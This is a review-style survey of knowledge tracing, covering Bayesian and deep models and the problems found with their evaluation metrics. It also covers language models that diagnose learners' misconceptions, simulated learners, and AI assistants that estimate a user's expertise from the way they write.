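Even one extra problem can make learners less likely to finish an assignment. *When the Finish Line Moves* (Lim, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examines an ASSISTments feature that gives learners a similar problem immediately after an error. Learners who saw the extra problem scored about 3.6 percentage points higher on the next problem, but a typical learner's chance of finishing the assignment fell from about 87% to 85%. Both effects were larger for weaker learners. Teachers chose whether to use the feature, so other differences between classes may explain some of this. But completion was still lower after the researchers accounted for assignment length, and they suspect that learners lose heart when the end of an assignment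 moves further away.

### Right answers that came from an AI

Lim and colleagues' scoring gives full marks for a right answer on the first attempt and less if the learner used hints. Their records run from 2023 to 2025, when a learner could also paste the problem into a chatbot. A right first answer copied from a chatbot would earn full marks, because the tutor records only its own hints. Gaming detectors would miss this too, because they check for rapid guesses and rapid requests for help, and a learner who spends a minute consulting a chatbot before typing the right answer appears to be working carefully.

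Knowledge tracing can show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose learners get a correct answer from an AI on a proportion a of problems, whether or not they have the skill. A learner without the skill answers correctly with probability a + (1 − a)G, where G is the ordinary guess rate. A learner with the skill answers wrongly with probability (1 − a)S, where S is the ordinary slip rate. The table uses G = 0.2 and S = 0.1.

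| Problems answered with AI | Right answers without the skill | Three right in a row without the skill | A right answer multiplies the odds of knowing the skill by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.8% | 4.5 |
| 25% | 40% | 6.4% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 60% | 21.6% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 92% | 77.9% | 1.1 |

A tutor that keeps its old parameters would still multiply the odds that a learner has the skill by 4.5 after each right answer, and it would still count three right answers in a row as mastery. But a learner without the skill who used AI for half the problems would get three in a row right more than one time in five.

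In this calculation, a wrong answer reduces the odds that the learner has the skill by the same factor as before, because wrong answers come only from problems the learner did alone. But if learners who lack the skill ask an AI more often than others do, right answers become even weaker evidence of skill. Wrong answers also become weaker evidence that a learner lacks it, because many of the learners who lack the skill no longer give any.

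The calculation leaves out what a learner might gain from the AI. Someone who copies an answer probably learns little, but someone who works through a good explanation may have the skill by the next problem. The tutor receives the same answer from both. It could tell them apart by giving them a few supervised problems without help, and it would make sense to rely mainly on those results when deciding whether a learner is ready to move on.

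## Neural networks that predict a learner's next answer

Bayesian knowledge tracing keeps a separate estimate for each skill, so wrong answers on fractions don't change its estimate for decimals. Designers also have to decide in advance which skill each question tests. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Spencer and colleagues, 2015) replaced the separate estimates with one neural network that receives all of a learner's answers in order and predicts the next one. The paper reported a large gain in accuracy, and other researchers spent several years working out how much of it was real.

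### How deep knowledge tracing works

After each answer, the network receives two facts: which skill or exercise the question belonged to, and whether the answer was right. A course with 50 skills therefore has 100 possible inputs. The network combines the latest input with its hidden state, a list of 200 numbers that summarises the learner's earlier answers:

new hidden state = F(old hidden state, latest answer)

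The network uses the new hidden state to calculate, for each skill, the probability that the learner would correctly answer a question on that skill if it came next.

Designers train the network on past learners' records by having it predict each next answer and adjusting F to reduce its errors. They don't decide what the 200 numbers stand for. The network can pick up patterns that Bayesian knowledge tracing leaves out, such as the tendency of learners who do well on one skill to do well on others.

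Researchers usually score these predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model that predicts 52% before every right answer and 51% before every wrong one would score 1, although its probabilities would be useless for deciding whether a learner has reached a mastery threshold.

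Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 for deep knowledge tracing and 0.67 for the standard Bayesian model on ASSISTments records from 2009–10, where the best earlier result was 0.69. On 1.4 million exercises from Khan Academy, a free online learning site, deep knowledge tracing scored 0.85 and the Bayesian model scored 0.68.

### How much of the gain was real

Part of the gain came from errors in the data. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues found that the ASSISTments file contained duplicate rows and that Piech and colleagues had misunderstood its format. If the same answer appears twice in a row, a model can predict the second by repeating the first. Gervet, Schneider and colleagues reproduce the corrected scores in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (2020). Deep knowledge tracing fell to 0.75, while a much simpler formula, based on how many questions the learner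 had already got right and wrong on the skill, scored 0.73.

The comparison was also unfair to the older model. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, recalculated the Bayesian model's score on the ASSISTments data and got 0.73 instead of 0.67. They suspected that the lower figure came from averaging a separate score for each skill, while the neural network's score pooled all the answers. Pooling gives a model credit for predicting that learners will get more answers right on easy skills than on hard ones. When they also added forgetting to the Bayesian model, which makes its estimates depend more on recent answers, its score rose to 0.83.

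Khajah and colleagues used the ASSISTments data from Piech and colleagues, so duplicate rows may have inflated the 0.83 as well. A model that relies on recent answers benefits most from repeated ones. Their results on other data are better evidence. The Bayesian model with forgetting, a measure of each learner's general ability and an automatic grouping of exercises into skills scored 0.75 on an engineering course, while the neural network scored 0.76. On Spanish exercises, the Bayesian model scored 0.85 and the neural network 0.84. For a course with 50 skills, the neural network has roughly 250,000 adjustable numbers and the standard Bayesian model has 200.

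Gervet and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on nine datasets. Their strongest simple model was a logistic regression, which calculates the log odds of a right answer by adding up terms for the learner's ability, the question's difficulty, and counts of the learner's earlier right and wrong answers, both on the skill and overall. It had the highest AUC on four datasets, and deep knowledge tracing, a neural network, had the highest on the other five. On four of those five, the neural network led by between 0.007 and 0.029. On the fifth it led by 0.056, but the lead fell to 0.016 once the researchers removed repeated attempts at the same question.

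So the neural network does predict better on some data, but by much less than the original result suggested, and only with a lot of records. On data from Squirrel AI, a Chinese tutoring system, it outperformed logistic regression only when Gervet and colleagues trained both on more than a million answers.

### Estimates that fall after a right answer

Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, found a fault that AUC had not revealed. The network sometimes raised its prediction for a skill after a learner got a question on that skill wrong, and sometimes lowered it after a right answer.

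The example involves two skills that learners often practised one after the other, ordering decimals and ordering fractions. When a learner got a decimals question wrong and the next question was on fractions, they got that wrong too in 367 of 448 cases. The network therefore learned to lower its fractions prediction after a decimals error. But training scored only its prediction for the next question, so training did little to make it lower its decimals prediction as well.

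Yeung and Yeung changed the training to penalise predictions that contradict the answer just given and to discourage large swings in the predictions from one answer to the next. The table shows the results. The percentages follow from their average scores, assuming every answer changed the prediction at least slightly.

| Data | Changes in the wrong direction, original | With the new training | AUC for the next answer, original | With the new training |
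|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 35% | 28% | 0.821 | 0.823 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 19% | 9% | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| ASSISTments 2017 competition | 44% | 35% | 0.734 | 0.729 |
| Engineering course | 63% | 26% | 0.816 | 0.835 |

On the engineering course, the original network moved its prediction the wrong way more often than the right way, yet its AUC was a respectable 0.816. On the 2015 data, a version with half as many wrong-way changes had visibly the same AUC as the original. A designer comparing the two by AUC alone would have had no reason to prefer the one with more sensible estimates.

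Bayesian knowledge tracing's estimates can also move the wrong way, but only with certain parameter values, which designers can rule out beforehand. Neural networks have no equally simple check. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report in *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems* that deep knowledge tracing's predictions for individual skills are often inconsistent when a tutor uses it during lessons, which makes it hard to decide when a learner has mastered a skill.

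### Language models as knowledge tracers

Deep knowledge tracing receives only labels and marks. A language model could also use the wording of a question and whatever it has learned about how people learn, but so far this extra information has not helped much with predicting answers. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tested four language models that anyone can download, without training them on learners' records. Always predicting a right answer would have been correct 51.3% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was correct 56.2% of the time and had an AUC of 0.559. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

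*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared several language models with specialised knowledge-tracing models and found that the specialised models predicted learners' answers better. The language models were also orders of magnitude slower and more expensive, which matters for a tutor that has to update its estimate after every answer.

Language models seem more useful for preparing the evidence. In a conversation with a tutor, nobody marks each reply right or wrong or notes which skill it involved. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each learner's turn this way in two collections of mathematics dialogues, and trained knowledge-tracing models on the labeled dialogues. Their own methods, one of which also used a language model for the tracing, predicted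 better than the others when there was little training data. With enough data, all the methods predicted well. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) describes that language-model method as the previous best for dialogue.

These models learn to predict GPT-4o's labels, so if GPT-4o marks a vague but correct reply as wrong, the error passes into the estimate. The available dialogues also don't show which conversations come from the same learner, so the method has to start each one with no history, as an AI assistant does with a new user.

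### Learners with few recorded answers

Most studies report one score for all of a learner's answers, which hides how poor the first predictions are. *Cold Start Problem* (2025) trained three neural networks on past learners and tested them only on new learners. All three predicted poorly at first and improved as the learners answered more questions.

The number of answers a tutor needs from a new learner depends on the method:

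| Method | Answers needed from a new learner |
|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | Three right in a row on each skill, in the earlier worked example |
| Logistic regression | About 60 across all skills |
| Deep knowledge tracing | About 10 across all skills |

The last two figures are from Gervet and colleagues' test on the Squirrel AI data. They are the number of answers each method needed to come close to its own best performance, an AUC of only about 0.77. After ten answers, the network predicts nearly as well as it can on this data, but its predictions still aren't reliable. Gervet and colleagues could not explain why the network needs so few answers. The Bayesian figure isn't directly comparable because it is the number of answers needed to pass a mastery threshold on one skill.

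*MAML-KT* (2026) trains a network to adjust to a new learner from a few answers. In five groups of ten new ASSISTments learners, it predicted answers to questions 3 to 10 with an average accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method in each group. On questions 11 to 15, the averages were 75.3% and 71.5%. The improvement is useful, but the network's accuracy on the early questions ranged from 66.8% to 75.9% between groups, and about one prediction in four was still wrong after ten answers.

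### What a correct prediction leaves unexplained

A network may correctly predict that a learner will get the next question wrong without having any information about why. Khajah and colleagues point out that a learner who was distracted on the last question is likely to do badly on the next one too. A network can use this pattern by lowering all its predictions after an error. Yeung and Yeung found that most of the predictions they plotted for one learner rose and fell together. For example, the prediction for whole-number subtraction moved up and down when the learner answered questions on decimals and fractions. These changes may be sensible as forecasts, but a teacher who took them as a record of knowledge would conclude that the learner kept forgetting how to subtract.

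The input can also make diagnosis impossible. One learner might ignore the decimal point, while another thinks that more decimal places make a number smaller. The first learner correctly says that 3.671 is larger than 3.4, then wrongly says that 3.12 is larger than 3.4. The other learner, given the same questions in the opposite order, also gets the first question right and the second wrong. If both questions are labelled "comparing decimals", the network receives the same input for both learners, so it must make the same predictions for them even though they hold opposite misconceptions.

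Labelling each question separately would distinguish them. But when Gervet and colleagues tried both kinds of label, the most accurate version on each dataset used skill labels. Individual questions usually had too few answers to learn from. Designers who choose the most accurate version may therefore discard the evidence about individual questions that they would need for a diagnosis.

Even a network that received the right evidence would not output its diagnosis. *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) still lists the opaque hidden state as a major concern. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) notes that the network gives no direct estimate of what a learner knows, and constructs one for each skill by averaging the network's predictions over the questions the learner answered on that skill. A tutor can compare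 this average with a threshold, but an average of 60% could describe a learner who half understands decimals or one who applies a wrong rule that happens to work on 60% of the questions.

*Going Beyond Better Data Prediction to Create Explanatory Models of Educational Data* (2017) observes that researchers usually judge models by how well they predict right and wrong answers, and much less often by how well they predict scores on a test after the lesson.

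### Whether prediction is enough to choose the next problem

A tutoring system that only has to pick the next problem may not need to explain its predictions. To choose a problem that the learner has about a 70% chance of solving, it needs an accurate probability, and the reason the learner might fail doesn't matter much. Gervet and colleagues defend opaque models on these grounds. They suggest using the most accurate model to choose problems and a separate, interpretable one to improve the course, rather than one model for everything.

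This is a good argument for that narrow use, provided the predicted probabilities are accurate as well as correctly ordered. On the 2009–10 ASSISTments data, Gervet and colleagues found that both the neural network and logistic regression greatly overestimated learners' chances on the hardest questions and underestimated them on the easiest. A tutor trying to choose questions that a learner has a 70% chance of answering correctly would often miss that target, and AUC would not reveal the problem because it measures only the order of the predictions.

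Deciding when to stop practice is harder. *From Predictive Models to Instructional Policies* (Rollinson and Brunskill) applied the same stopping rule to three older models that predicted algebra answers about equally well. The rule ended practice once another answer was very unlikely to change a model's prediction by one percentage point or more. The models would have stopped before the first question, giving learners no practice at all, on 6%, 26% and 59% of skills. The model with the 59% figure counted a learner's attempts but ignored whether the answers were right, so its predictions hardly changed with each answer.

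Piech and colleagues also used their network to plan whole sequences of exercises. For each possible next exercise, the network calculated how much the learner's predicted performance would rise. In a test with five topics and 30 exercises, finishing one topic before starting another did notably better than mixing them. But the researchers measured success by the network's own predictions, and no real learners followed the sequences. Khajah and colleagues cite experiments with people in which mixing led to better performance. The network had learned from existing records which answers tend to follow others, and those patterns don't establish what would happen if a tutor changed the order of exercises. This use of prediction needs evidence from controlled experiments, like the one Piech and colleagues planned on Khan Academy.

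## Language models that diagnose misconceptions

A learner who answers 14 when asked for 7² has probably multiplied 7 by 2. Unlike a deep knowledge tracing network, a language model can read the question, the answer and any comments the learner wrote, then describe a possible misconception in words. It can do this without a bug library like DEBUGGY's.

To help this learner, a tutor must notice that 14 is wrong, identify the misconception behind it, and use that diagnosis to teach. Researchers have usually tested these abilities one at a time, and a model that is good at noticing errors may be bad at identifying misconceptions.

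### Noticing an error

Language models can mark written work fairly well when they have a clear question and marking criteria. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, Savage and Rebello (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade explanations by more than 1,100 university students on three questions about energy and momentum. On each question, the share it marked fully correct was within 3 percentage points of a human grader's share. Two graders can reach the same total while disagreeing about which answers are right, so the 231 answers that both graded are better evidence. Their agreement on those answers ranged from 0.65 to 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

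A wrong method is harder to catch when the answer is right. *The Correct Answer Trap* describes a learner who works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because the question has negatives in it. The answer, −3, is correct, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. About 1.6% of the responses in the data, from the mathematics platform Eedi, had a right answer but a wrong method. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, detected 84% of these, but it also flagged 18% of the learners whose reasoning was sound. Because sound reasoning is so much more common, this produced about eight false alarms for every real misconception.

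BERT, a much older and smaller language model that the researchers trained on Eedi responses, found only 57% of the hidden misconceptions in the test data but wrongly flagged just 0.7% of sound answers, which comes to 35 real finds and about 16 false alarms. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that no simple yes-or-no detector will be good enough to use alone. But BERT's advantage may not last outside the test, because the data covered only 15 questions and two of them produced 71% of the hidden misconceptions. BERT may have learned what to look for on those two.

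Some benchmarks can't measure false alarms. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with more than 50 teams. In its "mistake identification" track, teams had to predict whether human annotators thought a tutor's reply had identified the learner's mistake clearly, partly or not at all. The best accuracy was 88%, compared with 74% for always choosing the most common answer. Every conversation contained a mistake, so the results don't measure how often a model would criticise correct work.

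*MisconceptDialogue* shows why this matters. It tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model whether a learner's latest response was correct, and varied how much of the earlier conversation it received. On the BEA conversations, all five models scored higher with more of the conversation. On another collection, MathDial, where three-quarters of the responses were correct, all five scored lower. The averages on MathDial explain the difference:

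| Average of five models on MathDial | Latest response only | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the models called wrong | 56% | 80% |
| Wrong responses they called wrong | 57% | 79% |
| Correct responses they called correct | 44% | 20% |

With more context, the models called more work wrong. On a dataset that contains only wrong work, this would raise their accuracy even if they were no better at telling right from wrong. On MathDial, their average accuracy fell from 47% to 35%, while a program that called every response correct would have scored 75%. Perhaps the earlier mistakes and corrections in a tutoring conversation led the models to expect another mistake.

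### Naming the misconception

The next experiment in *MisconceptDialogue* gave the same models 220 examples of wrong answers and a list of 55 misconceptions from school mathematics. Random guessing would have been right about 2% of the time. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was right 54.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 83% for factual misconceptions, such as a misremembered rule, but 46% for conceptual ones.

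Mistral-7B was the most accurate of the five models at judging MathDial responses but the worst at naming misconceptions, with at most 25.5% correct under any of the five methods tested. A benchmark that measures only whether a model spots mistakes is therefore a poor way to choose a model for diagnosis.

A list of 55 misconceptions is also short. Eedi ran a larger contest in 2024, in which models had to match the wrong options in multiple-choice questions to misconceptions. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Eedi, criticises the contest's dataset for using very general labels. It also points out that the dataset's suggested split puts the same misconceptions in the training and test data, so a good score doesn't prove that a model can recognise a misconception that wasn't in its training data.

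For their own test, they collected 922 real conversations between learners and human tutors. The tutors' diagnoses used 546 different labels, most of which appeared only once, and no label in the test data appeared in the training data. Their method has three steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads the question, the learner's answer and the conversation, and writes a short description of the likely misconception.
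2. **Retrieve.** A small model turns this description and all the labels into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar wording and meaning have similar lists. The program keeps the closest labels.
3. **Rerank.** A language model reads those labels and puts the best match first.

The first two steps are meant to avoid making the model choose among hundreds of labels at once. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the whole list in one go, it put the right label first less often than a program that only matched keywords. Reranking also helped. With Claude, it moved the right label into first place in 73 of 229 cases. The best system overall used a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on the tutors' labels.

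Some of that improvement was stylistic. Training taught Qwen to write short descriptions in the tutors' phrasing, which are easier to match to the tutors' labels even when the diagnosis is no better. The three steps are also less useful when the list is short. In *MisconceptDialogue*, they raised the accuracy of four models but lowered the best model's from 54.5% to 51.8%.

The learner who answered 14 for 7² comes from this dataset, and the example shows how uncertain the correct label can be. The tutor recorded that the learner confuses squaring with doubling, while the program's diagnosis was that the learner multiplies the base by the exponent. Both explain 14. Asking for 7³ would have helped to tell them apart, since multiplying by the exponent gives 21, but the tutor instead explained that 7² means 7 × 7. The learner typed "49" and then "ok", and the conversation ended. Mitton and colleagues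 treat the tutor's label as the truth, although in this case it was only a reasonable guess.

Other errors were more serious. One learner thought a line's gradient was the point where it crosses the y-axis, but the program diagnosed the learner as using only the horizontal change. The two descriptions share a topic and some vocabulary, but a lesson correcting one misconception would do little to correct the other. The researchers had also kept only the conversations where the tutor thought the misconception at least 75% likely. A program in real use would encounter doubtful cases too, and would need to detect when it had too little evidence for any diagnosis.

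### Larger models and real conversations

Larger models do much better when the problem is well defined. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) used 30 known misconceptions about Python. One is the belief that a program always checks both halves of an "and" condition. Suppose the first half checks whether a list has anything in it and the second half looks at the first item. A beginner with this misconception will expect an error when the list is empty, but Python stops after the first check.

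Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote two questions for each of 30 misconceptions, designing each question so that the misconception would lead to a particular wrong answer. Given that answer, 13 other models tried to pick the misconception from the list of 30. The six models from Anthropic and OpenAI were right 92% to 98% of the time, and the seven open-weight models, most of them much smaller, were right 53% to 88% of the time. No learners answered the questions, so the test left out wrong answers caused by slips, guesses and misreadings.

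In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 100 errors from real online mathematics lessons with human tutors. Two researchers first read the transcripts and either assigned each error to one of five causes, such as a slip in carrying out a method or a gap in understanding a concept, or decided that the transcript didn't support any diagnosis. They disagreed on 29 of the 100 and settled those by discussion, without seeing the models' answers. The models then classified the same errors, using the researchers' written definitions and 17 worked examples.

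The three models agreed with one another (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) much more than with the researchers' final labels (0.52 to 0.60). They often made the same mistake, so their agreement was not a reliable sign that they were right, and a majority vote among them (0.57) did no better than the best single model. Running Gemini 3.6 Flash at its maximum reasoning effort didn't help either.

All three models wrongly diagnosed conceptual gaps. In one transcript, a learner had correctly stated two division facts when the recording became unclear. The researchers made no diagnosis, but all three models chose a conceptual gap. When the researchers considered an error impossible to diagnose, the models withheld a diagnosis only 40% of the time and chose a conceptual gap 35% of the time. They also labelled most slips as conceptual gaps, although the sample had only six. One tutor whom Cohn and colleagues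 interviewed worried that learners who repeatedly get this kind of correction will start to believe they are bad at math.

The two researchers' agreement before their discussion was 0.59, about the same as the models' agreement with the final labels. This doesn't quite mean the models did as well as people. If each dispute ended with one of the two original labels, the average researcher matched about 85 of the 100 final labels, a kappa of roughly 0.8. That comparison favors the researchers, because they helped decide the final labels. A fairer one would need a third person who took no part in the discussion.

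### Models that nobody asked for a diagnosis

The models in that study diagnosed too much, but other models rarely mentioned misconceptions when grading. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared the comments of university instructors in Spain with those of three commercial models on 3,041 answers to computer science questions. The instructors flagged a misconception in 15% of their comments and the models in 5–7%. On the weakest answers, graded 0 to 2 out of 10, the instructors' rate rose to 31.5%, while the models' rate stayed at 5–7%.

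The study's design weakens these figures as evidence against the models. The researchers told the models to score coverage, reasoning, terminology and whether the learner could apply the ideas, but didn't ask them to look for misconceptions. They counted misconceptions by searching the comments for wording such as "confused" or "incorrect", so a comment that corrected a misconception without using one of the listed words would not have counted. They also didn't check whether the instructors' diagnoses were right. Instructors' comments averaged 59 words and the models' 23 to 28, so across all answers, the models flagged misconceptions about as often per word as the instructors did. But length can't explain the gap on the weakest answers, where instructors tended to write less than usual.

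Together, the two studies suggest that a model's feedback depends heavily on what it is asked to do. A model that has to choose a cause will often choose a misconception without good evidence, while one that only has to grade an answer may list what is missing without addressing the misunderstanding. Neither tendency would be obvious to a learner reading the feedback.

### How well human tutors do

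Human tutors can usually judge how much of the textbook explanation a learner knows, but they are much worse at identifying the learner's misconceptions. They tend to overestimate how much a learner understands correctly and underestimate how much the learner has wrong. Experienced teachers judge a learner's general level better than student tutors do.

Asking learners whether they understand is a poor way to find out what they know. *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring* analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates on research methods. The undergraduates' replies to questions like "Do you understand?" were very misleading. The quality of their answers to questions about the material was the most reliable guide to what they understood, while the quality of the questions they asked was only marginally useful.

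This affects how to read the scores above. When researchers treat tutors' labels as the truth, a model loses marks for disagreeing with a tutor who was wrong, and it can gain marks by copying tutors' habits. A low score still means the model is often wrong, unless the tutors are. But no score of this kind directly measures how accurate the model is about the learner.

Expert approval has a similar weakness. In *What Don't You Understand?*, Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026) gave GPT-4o quiz questions from online medical courses, the most common wrong answer to each, and the lecture transcripts. Experts rated the misconceptions it proposed as excellent, but they were judging whether a student could plausibly hold each one. Those ratings are useful for planning a lecture. They don't establish whether a particular student holds the misconception, which a tutor working with one learner needs to know.

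### Whether a diagnosis improves the teaching

Even if a model could name misconceptions reliably, its diagnoses would need to improve the lesson. *MisconceptDialogue* tested this by having the same five small models tutor simulated learners. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini played each learner, with instructions to hold a particular misconception. After up to five turns of tutoring, the learner attempted a new problem, and GPT-5 mini also judged whether the answer showed correct understanding.

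The researchers ran 106 scenarios with each tutor and varied what they told it about the learner. In one version, they told the tutor that the learner had a different misconception from the real one.

| Information given to the tutor | Simulated learners who succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the problem and the answer | 78.5% |
| The correct diagnosis | 76.6% |
| The tutor model's own diagnosis | 81.3% |
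| A deliberately wrong diagnosis | 80.8% |

The wrong diagnosis did slightly better than the correct one, by 4.2 percentage points, but chance could explain the difference. Two judges from other companies, Anthropic and Google, found similar gaps in the same direction. A second comparison put the diagnosis at the start of the tutor's instructions, with an explicit order to address it. The success rates were 82.1% with the wrong diagnosis and 81.7% with the right one. Llama-3.1-8B did 14 points better with the right diagnosis, while the other four models did slightly better with the wrong one.

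The experiment can't separate several possible explanations. Small models may make little use of a diagnosis, even when told to use it. They may also not need one, because the tutor also received the problem and the learner's wrong answer, so it could explain the correct method whatever the diagnosis was. Sleeman's algebra studies had already found that reteaching the method worked as well as explaining the error. The simulated learner might also have recovered after almost any sensible lesson, or the judge might have been too generous to detect a difference.

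The comparison doesn't rule out a modest benefit from diagnosis either. It could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, so it might have missed a benefit of a few points. The wrong diagnosis also came from the same broad category as the right one (factual, procedural or conceptual). A tutor that confused a conceptual misconception with a procedural one might do more harm.

The success rates depend heavily on how the conversations are marked. In a separate experiment, the researchers marked 2,250 of these conversations in several ways. Success was 42% when the final answer had to match the expected one exactly, and 81% when GPT-5 mini judged whether the learner had understood. This 39-point difference is far larger than the effect of any change to the tutor. On 100 of the clearer conversations, human annotators counted 88% as successes, close to GPT-5 mini's 89% and well above the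 52% from exact matching.

All of this evidence comes from small models. Two stronger ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored a few points higher than the others as tutors in the marking experiment, but the test with wrong diagnoses did not include them. A frontier model might well make better use of a correct diagnosis, but it might also follow a wrong one more closely.

### Why simulated learners are weak evidence

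Simulation let the researchers mislead a tutor on purpose, which would have been hard to justify with real learners. They also checked that the simulated learners behaved as intended. GPT-5 mini solved 98% of the final problems when it had no misconception to act out, 7% when it had a misconception but no tutoring, and 81% when it had both a misconception and tutoring.

These figures show that GPT-5 mini can play the part, but they also show the main limitation, which is that it could already solve nearly every problem. Its instructions were to act out a misconception and gradually show understanding if the tutor was effective. The tutor therefore only had to get the model to stop acting out the misconception, whereas a real learner has to learn something new. A general explanation may be enough to change the model's responses but not to teach a real learner.

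Yeltekin measured how well models can act out a misconception when answering a question. The six frontier models gave the answer that the misconception predicts between 85% and 97% of the time. Some smaller models did much worse, especially those trained mainly on computer code. Qwen3-coder did so only 45% of the time. In its written reasoning, it started from the misconception and then switched to solving the problem correctly. The researchers had told each model which misconception to use, and following a description of a wrong idea is a different task from making the errors that learners actually make.

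*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee et al., 2026) tested that second task using real conversations from Eedi. At each point in a conversation, a model wrote the learner's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the learner had written. Where the learner had made an error, models that were only told to act like a student made the same error 1–3% of the time. Smaller models trained on real conversations did so 5–8% of the time. Even a model given a summary of the whole conversation, including the learner's mistakes, made the same error only 19% of the time.

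The models without special training gave too many correct answers and wrote like chatbots. In one conversation, the real learner typed "yes" where a model wrote a punctuated sentence. Real learners averaged about four words per message, while one of these models averaged 11.

This is a demanding test, because nobody could predict every message a learner will send, and a simulated learner can be realistic without making a particular error at a particular moment. But the result matters for diagnosis, because the errors learners make and how little they write about them are what make diagnosis difficult. A tutor that does well with a simulated learner who explains its reasoning in full sentences may have little evidence to use when a real learner types "ok".

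Simulated learners can also produce opposite results, depending on how they are built. Those in *AdaTutor* needed feedback on their specific difficulty, while those in *MisconceptDialogue* did just as well when the tutor had the wrong diagnosis. A trial with real learners could compare tutoring with and without a diagnosis, which would avoid deliberately misleading anyone. It would need to test the learners later on problems they solve alone.

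## Assistants that infer expertise from a user's messages

A tutor can mark a learner's answers, but an AI assistant mostly receives questions, so it has to estimate a user's expertise from the way they write. *ProfiLLM* (David, Meidan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users whose files have been locked by ransomware. One asks, "How can I decrypt .locky files encrypted by ransomware?" and scores 5 out of 5 for knowledge of malware. The other writes that their PC wants money to free the files, and scores 2.

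Those scores are sensible guesses, but a user who has never heard of ransomware could copy the word "locky" from the screen, because the program adds ".locky" to the name of every file it locks.

### Signals and their other causes

In a study at Adobe, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, examined four signals in users' questions to an assistant for business software. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, added a fifth, which is how the user types. All five can have causes other than expertise:

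| Signal | How researchers measure it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Terms from the product's official dictionary | Words copied from a screen, lecture notes or an exam question |
| Sentence length | Words per sentence | Haste shortens sentences, and pasted text often lengthens them |
| Readability | A formula based on the length of words and sentences | A second language, or pasted text |
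| A language model's judgement | The model picks a level from written definitions | Any of the above, because the model reads the same text |
| Typing | Speed, pauses and corrections | A second language, tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment |

In the Adobe data, experts' questions were easier to read than those of intermediate users. Experts averaged 86 and intermediate users 79 on a scale where higher scores mean easier text. This is unexpected because readers tend to credit people who use longer words with more expertise.

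The language model's judgement came from a prompt based on one in *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rate the user in each of 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot on a five-level scale from novice to expert. Three of them checked the ratings by labelling 150 conversations using three levels, and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo at least 70% of the time. But GPT-4 Turbo had put about 76% of all users in the bottom two of its five levels. If the researchers' labels had similar proportions, they would have agreed with it about 62% of the time by chance. The researchers also judged the same text as GPT-4 Turbo, so both could overrate a user who had copied ".locky" from the screen.

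### Checking the estimate against a test or a self-rating

To check such labels, researchers need a separate measure of what users know. Many ask users to rate themselves. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025) compared self-ratings with a test. Its 515 participants rated their knowledge of a type of product, such as laptops or bicycles, and judged whether each of 30 statements about it was true. Each participant then talked to a shopping chatbot to find the product that best fitted a short story.

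The self-ratings correlated only weakly with the test scores. Self-rated novices found the right product more often than self-rated experts, 44% of the time against 36%. When the researchers grouped people by test score, experts did slightly better than novices, 40% against 36%. With roughly 170 people in each self-rated group and 100 in each tested group, chance could explain both differences. Kostric and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the results compelling evidence that people with little skill overrate themselves. The weak correlation is a better reason to distrust the self-ratings.

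The researchers then had language models estimate each participant's level from the conversation. They defined novices as the bottom fifth on the test, experts as the top fifth, and intermediates as everyone else. On average, experts wrote longer messages (17 words against 14) and mentioned more product features (9 per conversation against 7). The best model was right 52% of the time, while always answering "intermediate" would have been right about 60% of the time. The models didn't face the added difficulty of second-language writers, since all the participants had English as their first or main language.

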